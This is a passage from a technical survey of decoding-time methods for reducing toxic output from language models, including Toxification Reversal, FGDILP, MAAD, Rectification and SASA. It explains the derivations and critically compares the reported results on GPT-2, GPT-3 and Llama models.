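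- Positive: "The following text is kind, polite, positive, respectful and supportive:"

Before each new token, the model first reads the text once with each prefix. Every attention head produces a vector v that combines information from earlier tokens, and the program records these vectors at the last token. The difference

Δv = v(negative) − v(positive)

is the head's "toxification direction". The model then reads the text without a prefix, and the program changes each head's vector to

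v − (1 + ‖Δv‖)^0.4 · (1 + s)^0.6 · Δv

where s is the cosine similarity between v and the head's vector at the end of the negative prefix, or zero if that similarity is negative. The first factor strengthens the correction in heads that react strongly to the prefixes, and the second does so where the current text already resembles the negative prefix. If Δv has length 1 and s is 0.5, the program subtracts about 1.7 times Δv. Finally, it rescales the vectors in each layer to their original overall length, which keeps them within the range that later parts of the network normally receive.

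The positive prefix acts like the expert in DExperts. Adding any such prefix to a prompt changes the hidden vectors, and subtracting one prefixed run from the other cancels much of the change they share. On GPT-2 Large and non-toxic prompts, the method lowered the toxic rate from 38.2% to 17.5% and raised perplexity from 11.29 to 13.14. When Leong and colleagues replaced the positive run with the unprefixed text, the toxic rate was 15.2% but perplexity rose to 15.76. With the positive prefix and stronger steering, they got a similar toxic rate, 15.8%, at a lower perplexity of 13.74.

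DExperts did better on the automatic measure, with a toxic rate of 10.0%, but human evaluators judged Toxification Reversal's text less toxic in 18.8% of comparisons and more toxic in 9.4%, and saw no difference in the rest. Leong and colleagues suspect that the automatic score overstates how well DExperts works, because its trained modules may learn the same patterns as the toxicity classifier. This is plausible, and their reading of the outputs supports it. But the comparison covered only 50 samples, and agreement among the three evaluators was only fair.

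Most of the effect comes from the upper half of the network. Turning off the correction in the lowest 16 of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers hardly increased toxicity. In one example, the prompt ended just before a verb, and the unmodified model gave 14 violent or obscene verbs a combined probability above 20%. With the correction, that probability fell to nearly zero by about the sixteenth layer.

### Prefixes tailored to each prompt

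A fixed prefix describes toxicity in general, but one prompt may tend towards threats and another towards sexual insults. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, therefore let the model write the prefixes. Their method, FGDILP, works as follows:

1. The model writes several continuations of the prompt.
2. The program asks the model six yes-or-no questions about each continuation, covering general toxicity, sexual content, threats, identity attacks, profanity and insults.
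3. For each question, the continuation with the highest probability of "Yes" becomes a negative prefix. The least toxic continuation becomes the single positive prefix.
4. The program computes six difference vectors, one for each negative prefix, and merges them into a single direction to subtract.

Adding the six vectors together lowered the toxic rate sharply, to 24.9% in a test on toxic prompts, but raised perplexity from 23 to 120. FGDILP instead discards the smaller values in each vector. At each position, it then picks the sign with the greater total weight and keeps the largest value with that sign. The method still depends on hand-written text, which is now the six questions rather than the prefix.

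| GPT-2 Large | Toxic rate, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Toxic rate, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 38.9% | 12.01 | 85.8% | 12.98 |
| Toxification Reversal | 17.5% | 14.10 | 62.6% | 15.18 |
| FGDILP | 15.4% | 21.98 | 51.9% | 22.91 |

FGDILP's advantage on non-toxic prompts is doubtful, since Toxification Reversal reached 15.8% with stronger steering and far lower perplexity. The gain on toxic prompts is larger, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods at equal perplexity. The six categories seem to matter little. When Yi and colleagues chose the six most toxic continuations regardless of category, the toxic rate on toxic prompts was 52.5%, compared with 52.2% for the full method. Six random continuations gave 58.0%, so the benefit comes mainly from choosing clearly toxic prefixes.

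#### Chat models and harmful answers without harmful words

Yi and colleagues also tested FGDILP on 526 questions designed to draw harmful answers from chat models. They scored each answer with two classifiers, one given only the answer and the other, Meta's Llama Guard, given the question as well. Llama Guard could therefore classify "Yes, this is common sense" as hateful when it answered a question about whether disabled people are a burden.

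| | Toxic rate, answer alone | Toxic share, question and answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-7B | 71.2% → 31.0% | 58.4% → 52.9% |
| Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama | 51.1% → 4.1% | 50.2% → 33.5% |
| Llama 2-7B-chat | 32.1% → 10.0% | 27.6% → 28.8% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the first counts questions with at least one toxic answer in 25 and the second counts individual question-answer pairs. But the changes within them differ greatly. On Llama 2-7B-chat, the answers contained much less toxic language but were no less harmful in context. Yi and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard is sensitive to style as well as meaning. They also found that Llama 2-7B-chat's classifications of general toxicity matched Llama Guard's only 37% of the time, so the method may often have chosen the wrong prefixes. It's also possible that steering a model away from rude words does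 little to stop it from politely agreeing with a hateful premise.

### Editing the toxic part of the prompt

Templates have least to work with when the prompt is already abusive. The base model then expects more abuse anyway, so announcing that the text is toxic changes its predictions less. Shang, Cheng and colleagues, in *From Chaos to Cure*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, address the prompt itself. Their framework, MAAD, prepares training data by locating and editing toxic segments:

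1. A classifier trained on Jigsaw comments examines every run of one to three tokens in the prompt. The program flags those with an above-average influence on the toxicity score.
2. ChatGPT replaces the flagged segments. The edited prompt must have a toxicity score of at most 0.2 and a similarity to the original of at least 0.8.
3. The base model continues the edited prompt, which gives a cleaner response to learn from.

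Shang and colleagues then train a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the "Detoxifier", to turn an original prompt and response into the cleaner version. They first train it to copy on 20% of the data, so that it learns to leave good responses unchanged. At inference, the base model responds normally and the Detoxifier corrects the response. MAAD therefore needs a learned auxiliary module and doesn't belong with the template methods, although it addresses a problem that limits them.

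MAAD lowered GPT-2 XL's toxic rate from 58.4% to 7.1% on 10,000 random prompts and from 92.1% to 24.3% on the 5,000 most toxic prompts. Asking ChatGPT to edit the prompts without first locating the toxic segments lowered the rates only to 13.0% and 30.6%. The Detoxifier needs only text, so it also works with models that can be reached only through a company's interface. For a version of GPT-3, it reduced average maximum toxicity on the random prompts from 0.453 to 0.172.

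Perplexity fell too, from 32.6 to 26.2 for GPT-2 XL on the random prompts. This is weak evidence that MAAD preserves the base model's writing, because the Detoxifier, a much newer model, produces the final text. After correction, the toxic rates for four quite different base models were all between 5.9% and 7.1%, which suggests that the Detoxifier largely determines the result. Learning to respond as if the prompt were clean could also cause problems when the abuse is the subject, such as when a moderator asks about a quoted insult.

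### Wording, coverage and extra computation

Templates are easy to write, but their effects are hard to predict from their wording. Schick and colleagues replaced their descriptions with keywords such as "rude" and "hateful". With the keywords at λ = 100, 36.9% of continuations were toxic, a higher share than with the full descriptions at λ = 50. In the yes-or-no test, dropping the words "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced accuracy for almost every model, while several changes to the question itself made little difference. Leong and colleagues also found that results varied with the prefix, and they did not search for the best one.

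A template suppresses only what the model associates with the template's wording. If the training text rarely connected a newer slur or a coded insult with words like "toxic" or "rude", the template won't make it more likely and the method won't detect it. For the same reason, templates may not work well in languages with little training text, where the lack of labelled data is one of the main reasons to want them. Schick and colleagues tested the method only in English.

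Self-Debiasing can increase bias even in a category that its template names. In a separate test of stereotypes, Schick and colleagues used a template about discrimination and measured how often three models preferred the more stereotyped of two sentences. This preference weakened overall but grew stronger for sexual orientation in all three models. The researchers suggest that both sentences in a pair were often discriminatory, so the template couldn't be used to distinguish them.

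Naming categories does give users control. A crime writer can suppress slurs and leave violence alone by changing one sentence.

These methods require extra computation for every token, whereas a plain instruction only lengthens the prompt. Self-Debiasing processes two versions of the text for one description and seven for six descriptions. Toxification Reversal processes three, and the third can be processed only after the other two. FGDILP processes eight, after generating continuations and prompting the model with questions about them. With small models, processing versions in parallel can offset some of the added time. On GPT-2 Large, Leong and colleagues measured 828 milliseconds per continuation for Toxification Reversal and 943 for DExperts. Skipping the lowest 16 layers reduced Toxification Reversal's time to 756 milliseconds.

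## Rectification: capping tokens that lead towards a toxic ending

Self-Debiasing scores a token by how well it fits a toxic text at that moment, but a text can turn abusive gradually. "He leaned out of the window and yelled" contains no rude word, yet it makes an insult likely a few tokens later. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (Cao et al., 2023) introduces Rectification, which caps each token's probability according to how likely the finished text is to be toxic. A separate, smaller model predicts this likelihood, and the method needs only the base model's next-token probabilities. Saglam and Kalogerias credit it with an optimality guarantee, which rests on two theorems adapted from research on "dead ends" in reinforcement learning.

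### Dead ends

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent moves through situations, called states, and learns which actions earn the most reward. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied tasks where a wrong step can make failure inevitable long before it becomes visible, in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. A dead end is a state from which every course of action leads to an undesired outcome.

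A related Microsoft patent application, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* by Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), illustrates the problem with a game in which an agent must cross a narrow bridge. Any step off the bridge makes failure certain, but the game continues for a random number of moves. An agent trained to avoid dead ends learned to cross a 25-step bridge in fewer than 3,000 attempts, while the inventors estimate that ordinary methods could need tens of millions.

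*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to intensive-care patients with sepsis. Its "security condition" limits how often a doctor should choose a dangerous treatment. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death, the doctor should choose it at most 20% of the time. The condition doesn't identify the best treatment, which would require far more data.

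### Writing as a series of decisions

In Rectification, the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. A token that completes a toxic text gets a reward of −1, and every other token gets 0. The value function Q_D(s, a) is the expected total reward after adding a to s, so a value of −0.8 means an 80% chance of a toxic ending.

The probability of a toxic ending depends on how the text continues. −Q*_D is the lowest achievable probability, reached when every later token is the best possible choice. −Q^π_D is the probability when a particular policy π, such as the base model, generates the rest.

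A true dead end makes a bad outcome certain, which is too strict for language, since people may disagree about whether the finished text is toxic. Cao and colleagues therefore define a β-dead-end as an unfinished text that will become toxic with probability at least β. Their version of the security condition is

P(s, a) + F(s, a) ≥ λ ⟹ π(s, a) ≤ 1 − βλ

Here π(s, a) is the probability of choosing token a after text s, and P(s, a) is the probability that a leads to a β-dead-end. F(s, a) is the probability that a ends the text immediately with a result that counts as toxic with probability above β.

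When a model writes alone, adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so λ is either 0 or 1. With β = 0.8, a token that leads to a β-dead-end is capped at a probability of 0.2, and other tokens are not capped. Values of λ between 0 and 1 matter in settings such as dialogue, where the next state also depends on someone else's reply.

### The two theorems

Cao and colleagues first prove that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing tokens, satisfies the security condition for every β and λ if

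π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q*_D(s, a)

From a β-dead-end, even the best continuation has an expected reward of −β or lower. A token that leads to one with probability λ therefore has a value of at most −βλ, so its cap is at most 1 − βλ. The developer doesn't need to know which texts are β-dead-ends or choose a value for β.

Since nobody knows Q*_D exactly, the second theorem allows an approximation. Capping at 1 + Q_D(s, a) still satisfies the condition if Q_D meets three requirements:

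1. **Q_D(s, a) ≤ −β for every token a at every β-dead-end s.** Otherwise a text that is probably lost could look safe. The approximation may exaggerate the danger but not understate it beyond this limit.
2. **Q_D(s, a) ≤ E[ r + maxₐ′ Q_D(s′, a′) ]**, where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the text after adding a, and a′ is a possible next token. This passes the warning back one step. Without it, Q_D could recognise a β-dead-end but put no cap on the token that leads to it.
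3. **Q_D(s, a) ≤ 0 everywhere.** A positive value could cancel out a real danger. Suppose a remark in a dialogue has an even chance of leading to a dead end worth −0.8 or to a safe state wrongly valued at +0.8. The average is zero, so the remark would have no cap.

Training can easily enforce the ban on positive values by clipping the numbers the network learns to predict. The other two requirements are harder to guarantee. The true value function Q^π_D of any writer π satisfies all three, because no writer does better than the best possible one, and this justifies learning Q^π_D from existing text. But a neural network only approximates that function, and nobody has a complete list of β-dead-ends to check the approximation against.

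### What the caps allow

Take the prompt "My neighbour is a" again, and suppose that the next token ends the text. Here −Q_D is the probability that the finished text counts as toxic. The figures are invented:

| | "moron" | "teacher" | "baker" | Each of ten rarer insults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base probability | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Q_D | −0.80 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.85 |
| Cap, 1 + Q_D | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
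| After capping | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| After rescaling | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.017 |

The cap reduces the probability of "moron" to a third of its original value. The rarer insults are more likely to count as toxic, but the cap has no effect on them because their probabilities are already far below 0.15.

The capped probabilities add up to only 0.60, so the program has to assign the missing 0.40 before it can sample. The simplest way is to divide every probability by 0.60, but this raises "moron" to 0.33, well above its cap, and makes each rarer insult more likely than it was originally. The chance of a toxic text still falls, from 58% to 43%. Cao and colleagues describe truncating the base model's probabilities at the cap, but their theorems apply to the distribution the program samples from, so rescaling can break the condition that the truncation was meant to satisfy.

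In this example, the program could avoid the problem by giving all the missing probability to "teacher" and "baker". Every token would then stay within its cap, and the chance of a toxic text would be 28%. No solution exists if the caps add up to less than one, as when only two tokens are available and each has a cap of 0.2. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri divide each cap by the sum of all the caps, which would give each of these two tokens a probability of 0.5. They describe the procedure as guaranteed to be secure, but it isn't in this case. A large vocabulary usually contains enough safe tokens to avoid this, but a short list of candidates after an abusive prompt may not.

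The theorem limits each token's probability separately but not their combined probability, so a model can stay within every cap and still produce a great deal of toxic text. Suppose the base model gave "moron" a probability of 0.20 and each of the ten rarer insults 0.08. Every token would be within its cap, so Rectification would change nothing. The model would always write an insult, and the text would count as toxic 84% of the time.

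This weakness comes from uncertain labels or a learned Q_D. Either can leave many caps low but not zero, and the small remaining risks can add up. If every finished text were definitely toxic or definitely civil and Q_D were exact, any token that completed a toxic text would have a value of −1 and a cap of zero, so a program that applied every cap could never finish a toxic text.

#### The threshold

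Rectification has a setting ε that makes the caps stricter:

cap = (1 + Q_D(s, a) − ε) / (1 − ε)

The method removes tokens for which 1 + Q_D is below ε. In the example, ε = 0.3 removes all eleven insults. After rescaling, "teacher" has a probability of 0.73 and "baker" 0.27, both below their new caps of 0.93. A lower cap still satisfies the security condition, so the theorems remain valid, but they don't help the user choose ε. If ε is too high, the method may remove every token.

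The threshold deals with rare toxic tokens, which the original caps leave alone. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) base their method on this kind of filter in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. The method removes any token after which the base model's chance of finishing safely would be below a threshold c, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. They prove that the finished text is at least as likely to be safe as it would be without the filter, and that this likelihood is at least c.

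They also limit how often the filter interferes with texts that would have been safe anyway. If the base model finishes safely 90% of the time on every prompt, setting c = 0.1 affects at most about 1.2% of its safe texts. These proofs assume exact values and at least one acceptable token at every step. When the values are learned, Einbinder and colleagues choose c using a separate set of safe texts, which restores the limit on unnecessary interference but not the safety guarantee.

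### Learning from stored text

Cao and colleagues used two models, one to label finished texts and another to predict those labels from unfinished ones. The labelling model was a BERT classifier trained on Jigsaw comments. Texts to which it gave a toxicity probability above 50% received a reward of −1. Because they used this separate classifier, the main experiments did not train directly on Perspective, the tool used to grade the results. Quark and PPO had trained on it directly.

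To train the prediction model, the researchers took the first 11 tokens of comments from Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million online comments, and had the language model write ten continuations of each. They kept only the most and the least toxic. This produced 312,000 training texts with clear contrasts, but it also distorted the risk estimates. Whether one or nine of the ten continuations were toxic, the stored pair contains one toxic and one civil text, which suggests a risk of 50%. The network therefore learns the values of an artificial writer instead of the base model's. This is allowed in principle, because the second theorem covers the true value function of any writer, but the caps may be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others.

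The network learns from one token at a time, using a method similar to SARSA. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items in each training example. For a stored text in which token a′ follows token a, training moves Q_D(s, a) towards

r + clip( Q_D(s′, a′), between −1 and 0 )

Training pushes the value of the last token of a toxic text towards −1. It then uses that lower value to update the value of the token before it, and with repeated training the low values spread back through the text. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies Q_D(s′, a′), so that the target doesn't shift with every training step.

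Standard Q-learning would use the highest value among all possible next tokens instead of the value of the token that followed. Most tokens in the vocabulary never appear after a given text in the training data, and some of these will have values close to zero by accident. The highest value would therefore almost always be near zero and would no longer indicate that a toxic ending is likely.

Even an exact Q*_D would probably help little with detoxification. Until an outright insult appears, there is usually some civil way to finish a sentence, so the lowest achievable risk is close to zero and the cap is close to 1. Q^π_D is more useful because it reflects how texts tend to end, but it is stricter than the theorem requires and can interfere with harmless writing.

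During generation, the program uses top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling could leave only a few near-synonyms. For example, if three insults together had 90% of the probability, nucleus sampling might discard every civil alternative before the caps took effect.

The prediction model is based on GPT-2 Small and, like the modules of GeDi and DExperts, can guide much larger models that share its vocabulary.

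### Results with sampled text

The main test used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. "Filter" is Welbl and colleagues' method of drawing up to four continuations and keeping an acceptable one.

| | Toxic rate, toxic prompts | Toxic rate, non-toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 83.2% | 32.3% |
| PPLM | 78.0% | 22.2% |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 100 | 58.7% | 11.5% |
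| DAPT | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Filter | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 36.9% | 9.5% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4, plus filter | 4.6% | 0.6% |

The paper's introduction reports the drop from 83.2% to 18.5% for GPT-2 XL, but the results table lists the model as GPT-2, the name the paper otherwise uses for the 117-million-parameter version.

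Rectification's performance depends heavily on the threshold. With ε = 0.1, it did slightly worse than Self-Debiasing and DAPT. Only the strictest setting beat the filter on toxic prompts, and no setting beat it on non-toxic prompts. However, the filter may need to generate four times as much text, and it works best on prompts that often lead to civil text. The two methods combine well because Rectification gives the filter better continuations to choose from.

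Cao and colleagues also list DExperts at 11.8% on non-toxic prompts. That figure matches the one Liu and colleagues reported in 2021 for GPT-2 Large, a different base model, so it is weak evidence of which method is better.

### The cost in perplexity

The researchers used beam search to generate one GPT-2 XL continuation for each of the 1,225 challenging prompts, as Schick and colleagues had done.

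| GPT-2 XL | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Filter | 17.4% | – |
| Rectification, ε = 0 | 30.8% | 17.4 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 23.8% | 17.6 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.2 | 16.3% | 18.5 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 10.1% | 21.6 |

Rectification produced about a third as many toxic continuations as the strongest Self-Debiasing setting, at almost the same perplexity. Some of that gap may come from changes in Perspective, because the first two rows repeat scores from Schick and colleagues' 2021 paper.

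Rectification raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 23% at ε = 0.3. Because that text is mostly harmless, the increase mainly measures how much the method interferes when it doesn't need to, not the fluency of the detoxified continuations. The table also doesn't include ε = 0.4, the setting that produced the 18.5% toxic rate.

Beam search may suit the caps better than random sampling, because it can drop an insult as soon as the insult's capped probability falls below that of a civil word. In the "My neighbour is a" example, picking the most probable token after capping would always give "teacher", while sampling would still produce an insult half the time. Rescaling the probabilities also doesn't matter when the program picks the top token, because it leaves their order unchanged.

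### GPT-3, human ratings and threats

The researchers tested the same prediction model, which was trained on texts from GPT-2 XL, on a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The GPT-3 interface normally returned log probabilities for up to five tokens per step, but OpenAI gave the researchers access to 100. They set the probability of every other token to zero, rescaled the remaining probabilities, applied Rectification and chose the most likely token at each step.

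GPT-3's share of toxic continuations on the challenging prompts fell from 53.8% to 20.8% with ε = 0 and 4.9% with ε = 0.3, compared with 17.5% for the filter. This is strong evidence that a small model can guide a much larger one with the same vocabulary. The reduction was greater than for GPT-2 XL. Cao and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3 producing more varied tokens after toxic prompts, but the GPT-2 XL test used beam search, so the difference in decoding could also explain the gap.

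Human raters compared Rectification at ε = 0.3 with Self-Debiasing at λ = 100 on 150 challenging prompts. They judged Rectification's text less toxic in 26.6% of comparisons and more toxic in 15.3%, and saw no difference in the rest. Grammar and coherence were about equal. The raters agreed only moderately with one another about toxicity, but their preference supports the automatic finding that Rectification's text is less toxic.

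Rectification was less effective against threats. At ε = 0.3, the share of GPT-2 XL's continuations that contained a threat fell from 16.2% to 8.3%, compared with 7.1% for the filter and 6.7% for Self-Debiasing. Only 0.3% of the comments used to train the BERT classifier were threats, so it probably missed many of them. If the classifier gives a threatening text a reward of 0, even an exact value function will rate that ending as safe.

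An example from the paper shows the benefit of acting early. The prompt, which ends with an opening quotation mark, describes a taxi driver who "drives away yelling". GPT-2 XL continued with a death threat and an insult, which Perspective scored at 0.96. When Rectification controlled the continuation from its first token, the score was 0.03. When it took over only after GPT-2 XL had written "I'm going to kill", it avoided the insult, but the violent opening remained and the score was 0.44.

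## SASA: steering by the model's own hidden states

Rectification trains a second network to estimate whether an unfinished text will turn toxic, but the base model's hidden state for that text may already contain much of the same information. In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) use that state directly. Their method, SASA ("self-disciplined autoregressive sampling"), fits a boundary between toxic and civil text in the hidden states, then favours tokens that move the text towards the civil side. It changes no weights, computes no gradients and uses no prompt template. The paper is the final version of the one with the 2024 comparison table, and it proves that SASA's formula is the best solution to a stated problem.

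### Fitting the boundary

The researchers pass about two million Jigsaw comments through the base model and keep the last-layer hidden state at each comment's final token. They model the hidden states of the civil and toxic comments as two Gaussian distributions with different means, μ₊ (civil) and μ₋ (toxic), and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each component of the vectors varies and which components vary together.

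For a new hidden state g, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

log N(g; μ₊, Σ) − log N(g; μ₋, Σ) = 2w · (g − b)

where w = ½ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) and b = ½(μ₊ + μ₋). The squared terms in g cancel because both clouds have the same covariance, so the boundary is flat. A positive value means that g looks more like a civil comment. Fitting this classifier takes only averages and one matrix inversion, with no training loop.

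The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to components that separate the groups reliably. Suppose civil and toxic comments differ by 1 on average in one component with a variance of 100, and by 0.5 in another with a variance of 0.25. If the two components are uncorrelated, w gives the second one 200 times the weight of the first, because the difference in the first is small relative to its variance.

Ko and colleagues count a comment as non-toxic only if its toxicity label is exactly 0, which gives 1,401,758 non-toxic comments and 597,754 toxic ones. Liu and colleagues, who used the same collection for DExperts, found only about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. Nearly three-quarters of SASA's toxic group are therefore comments that most annotators did not mark as toxic. SASA's boundary reflects a cautious definition of toxicity, since it separates comments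 that no annotator marked as toxic from all the rest.

The classifier's accuracy stopped improving at about 500,000 comments, so a quarter of the data would have been enough. If the data are instead pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, a similar formula works on the differences between the two hidden states.

The boundary is a learned auxiliary module, but a very small one. The vector w has 4,096 numbers for Llama 2-7B, while RAD's reward model is a full GPT-2 Small model.

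### Scoring the candidates

SASA chooses each token as follows:

1. The base model computes its logits z, and nucleus sampling removes the unlikely tokens. MIT's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025) gives an example with roughly ten tokens left.
2. The program appends each remaining candidate v to the text and runs the base model to get the new hidden state g(v).
3. It computes the candidate's margin, m(v) = w · (g(v) − b) / ‖w‖. This is the distance from the boundary, positive on the civil side and negative on the toxic side.
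4. A softmax turns the margins into normalised margins π_m, which are all positive and add up to one.
5. The program samples from softmax(z + β π_m), where β sets the strength of the steering.

Adding the same amount to every margin leaves the softmax normalisation in step 4 unchanged, so b cancels out and only the differences between candidates matter. MIT's description, in which the procedure encourages tokens on the civil side of the boundary and penalises those on the toxic side, is therefore slightly inaccurate. In the middle of an abusive sentence, where every candidate may be on the toxic side, SASA promotes the least toxic one. When every candidate is civil, it still favours those furthest from the boundary, so it also changes harmless text.

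SASA can change the probabilities of the next word sharply. In one of the paper's examples, the candidates after a toxic prompt were "and", "which", "even", "as" and "so". The base model gave "and" a probability of 0.58 and "even" only 0.04. SASA raised "even" to 0.99 and reduced "and" to almost zero, although neither word is offensive. Perhaps "and" would have led to more abuse, but the two hidden states could also differ for reasons unrelated to toxicity. In a more obvious case, the base model gave "die" a probability of 0.03 after a prompt that ended in "I wish you", and SASA reduced it to 0.003.

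SASA fits its boundary to complete comments but applies it to unfinished ones, which may be a weakness. RAD avoids this mismatch by scoring every prefix of every comment during training. The base model's hidden states may partly compensate, since the model uses them to predict what comes next, so they probably contain some information about how a sentence will continue.

### Why the formula is optimal

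Proposition 1 in the paper states that step 5 gives the best possible answer to a trade-off between a high margin and staying close to the base model. Let π_ref(i) be the base model's probability for token i. The task is to find probabilities pᵢ that add up to one and maximise

Σᵢ pᵢ π_m(i) − (1/β) Σᵢ pᵢ log( pᵢ / π_ref(i) )

The first sum is the expected normalised margin and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. To include the condition that the probabilities add up to one, we add a term with a multiplier λ, which gives the Lagrangian:

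L = Σᵢ pᵢ π_m(i) − (1/β) Σᵢ pᵢ log( pᵢ / π_ref(i) ) + λ( Σᵢ pᵢ − 1 )

At the best solution, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

π_m(i) − (1/β) [ log( pᵢ / π_ref(i) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = π_ref(i) · exp(β π_m(i)) · exp(βλ − 1)

The last factor is the same for every token, so its only role is to make the probabilities add up to one. It must therefore equal 1/Z, where Z = Σⱼ π_ref(j) exp(β π_m(j)), and the solution is

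p*ᵢ = π_ref(i) · exp(β π_m(i)) / Z

Since π_ref is the softmax of the logits z, this is the same as softmax(z + β π_m).

A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that p* is a maximum. But if we use the last equation to replace π_ref in the original objective, the objective for any p becomes

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p*)

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. Every other choice therefore scores lower.

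Here is the "My neighbour is a" example with invented figures and β = 5:

| | "moron" | "teacher" | "baker" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base probability, π_ref | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Normalised margin, π_m | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| exp(5 π_m) | 1.65 | 4.48 | 20.09 |
| π_ref · exp(5 π_m) | 0.99 | 1.34 | 2.01 |
| New probability | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The products add up to 4.34, and dividing each by this total gives the last row. The new distribution has an objective value of 0.29. The unchanged base model scores 0.21 because its expected margin is low, and always choosing "baker" scores 0.14 because it departs far from the base model. With β = 50, the penalty for departing from the base model is smaller, and the best distribution gives "baker" a probability above 0.999.

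The derivation holds for scores from any source. Replacing π_m with RAD's rewards therefore proves that RAD's formula is optimal in the same sense, although Ko and colleagues note that RAD uses the formula without a theoretical justification and list its guarantee as "unknown" in their table. Replacing tokens with whole continuations gives the known solution for PPO. The proof takes the scores as given and covers only one token at a time.

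### Results on Llama 2

The main experiments compare SASA with RAD, using 25 continuations per prompt. On the challenging prompts, SASA reached the lowest toxicity:

| Llama 2-7B, challenging prompts | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.870 | 97.4% | 5.28 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.684 | 76.5% | 5.92 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.550 | 58.0% | 6.86 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.481 | 49.9% | 7.33 |
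| SASA, β = 50 | 0.624 | 68.6% | 6.75 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.528 | 56.9% | 7.03 |
| SASA, β = 300 | 0.442 | 46.8% | 7.17 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.20 |

SASA normalises its margins and RAD uses its rewards directly, so the same β doesn't mean the same steering strength. It makes more sense to compare the methods at similar perplexity. At the strongest settings, SASA is better on both measures, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.426 against RAD's 0.481. With milder steering, RAD is better, reaching 0.550 at a perplexity of 6.86, compared with SASA's 0.624 at 6.75. The two methods are about equal near a perplexity of 7.0.

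RAD and SASA differed most on threats. RAD at β = 500 lowered the reported probability from 0.308 to 0.099, while SASA lowered it to 0.024. They were almost equal on profanity (0.392 and 0.380). This fits the idea that SASA's boundary captures more than a list of rude words.

Very strong steering may also make the toxicity scores look better than they should. At β = 500, a difference of 0.01 between two tokens' normalised margins multiplies the odds between them by almost 150, so one token will often get nearly all the probability. That would explain why going from β = 300 to 500 changed so little. It would also make the 25 continuations more alike, and the highest of 25 similar scores is closer to their average. Some of the drop in average maximum toxicity could therefore come from a loss of variety, which Ko and colleagues did not measure. The same concern applies to RAD.

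### Other prompts and models

The researchers also tested with prompts from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia, and AttaQ, a collection of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. The table shows average maximum toxicity at β = 500, with perplexity in brackets where the paper reports it.

| | Unmodified | RAD | SASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-7B, non-toxic prompts | 0.323 (5.14) | 0.143 (6.41) | 0.101 (7.59) |
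| Llama 2-7B, BOLD | 0.214 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Llama 2-7B, AttaQ | 0.468 | 0.264 (10.5) | 0.142 (6.3) |
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic prompts | 0.327 (6.62) | 0.114 (10.05) | 0.083 (12.12) |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging prompts | 0.883 (6.88) | 0.383 (10.26) | 0.267 (15.40) |

SASA most clearly outperforms RAD on AttaQ, where both its toxicity and its perplexity are much lower. But Yi and colleagues' test of FGDILP on a chat model showed that less abusive answers can be just as harmful, so Perspective scores measure only part of what AttaQ's questions were designed to test.

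On BOLD, only 3% of prompts led to a toxic continuation without steering, and both methods reduced this to zero. Their scores still differ, but both are very low. In a check for gender bias on the same dataset, unmodified Llama 2 had a toxic rate of 6.6% on prompts about actresses and 3.1% on an equal number about actors. SASA lowered both rates to zero, while RAD lowered them to 0.3% for actresses and zero for actors.

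On the non-toxic prompts, SASA reached lower toxicity than RAD but had a worse trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. With Llama 2, RAD had an average maximum toxicity of 0.143 at a perplexity of 6.41, while SASA reached 0.146 only at a perplexity of 7.34.

#### A model tuned to follow instructions

SASA worked better on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct than on Llama 2. On the challenging prompts, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.727 to 0.234 and the toxic rate from 89.2% to 17.1%. At a perplexity of about 7.4, average maximum toxicity was 0.283 with SASA and 0.408 with RAD.

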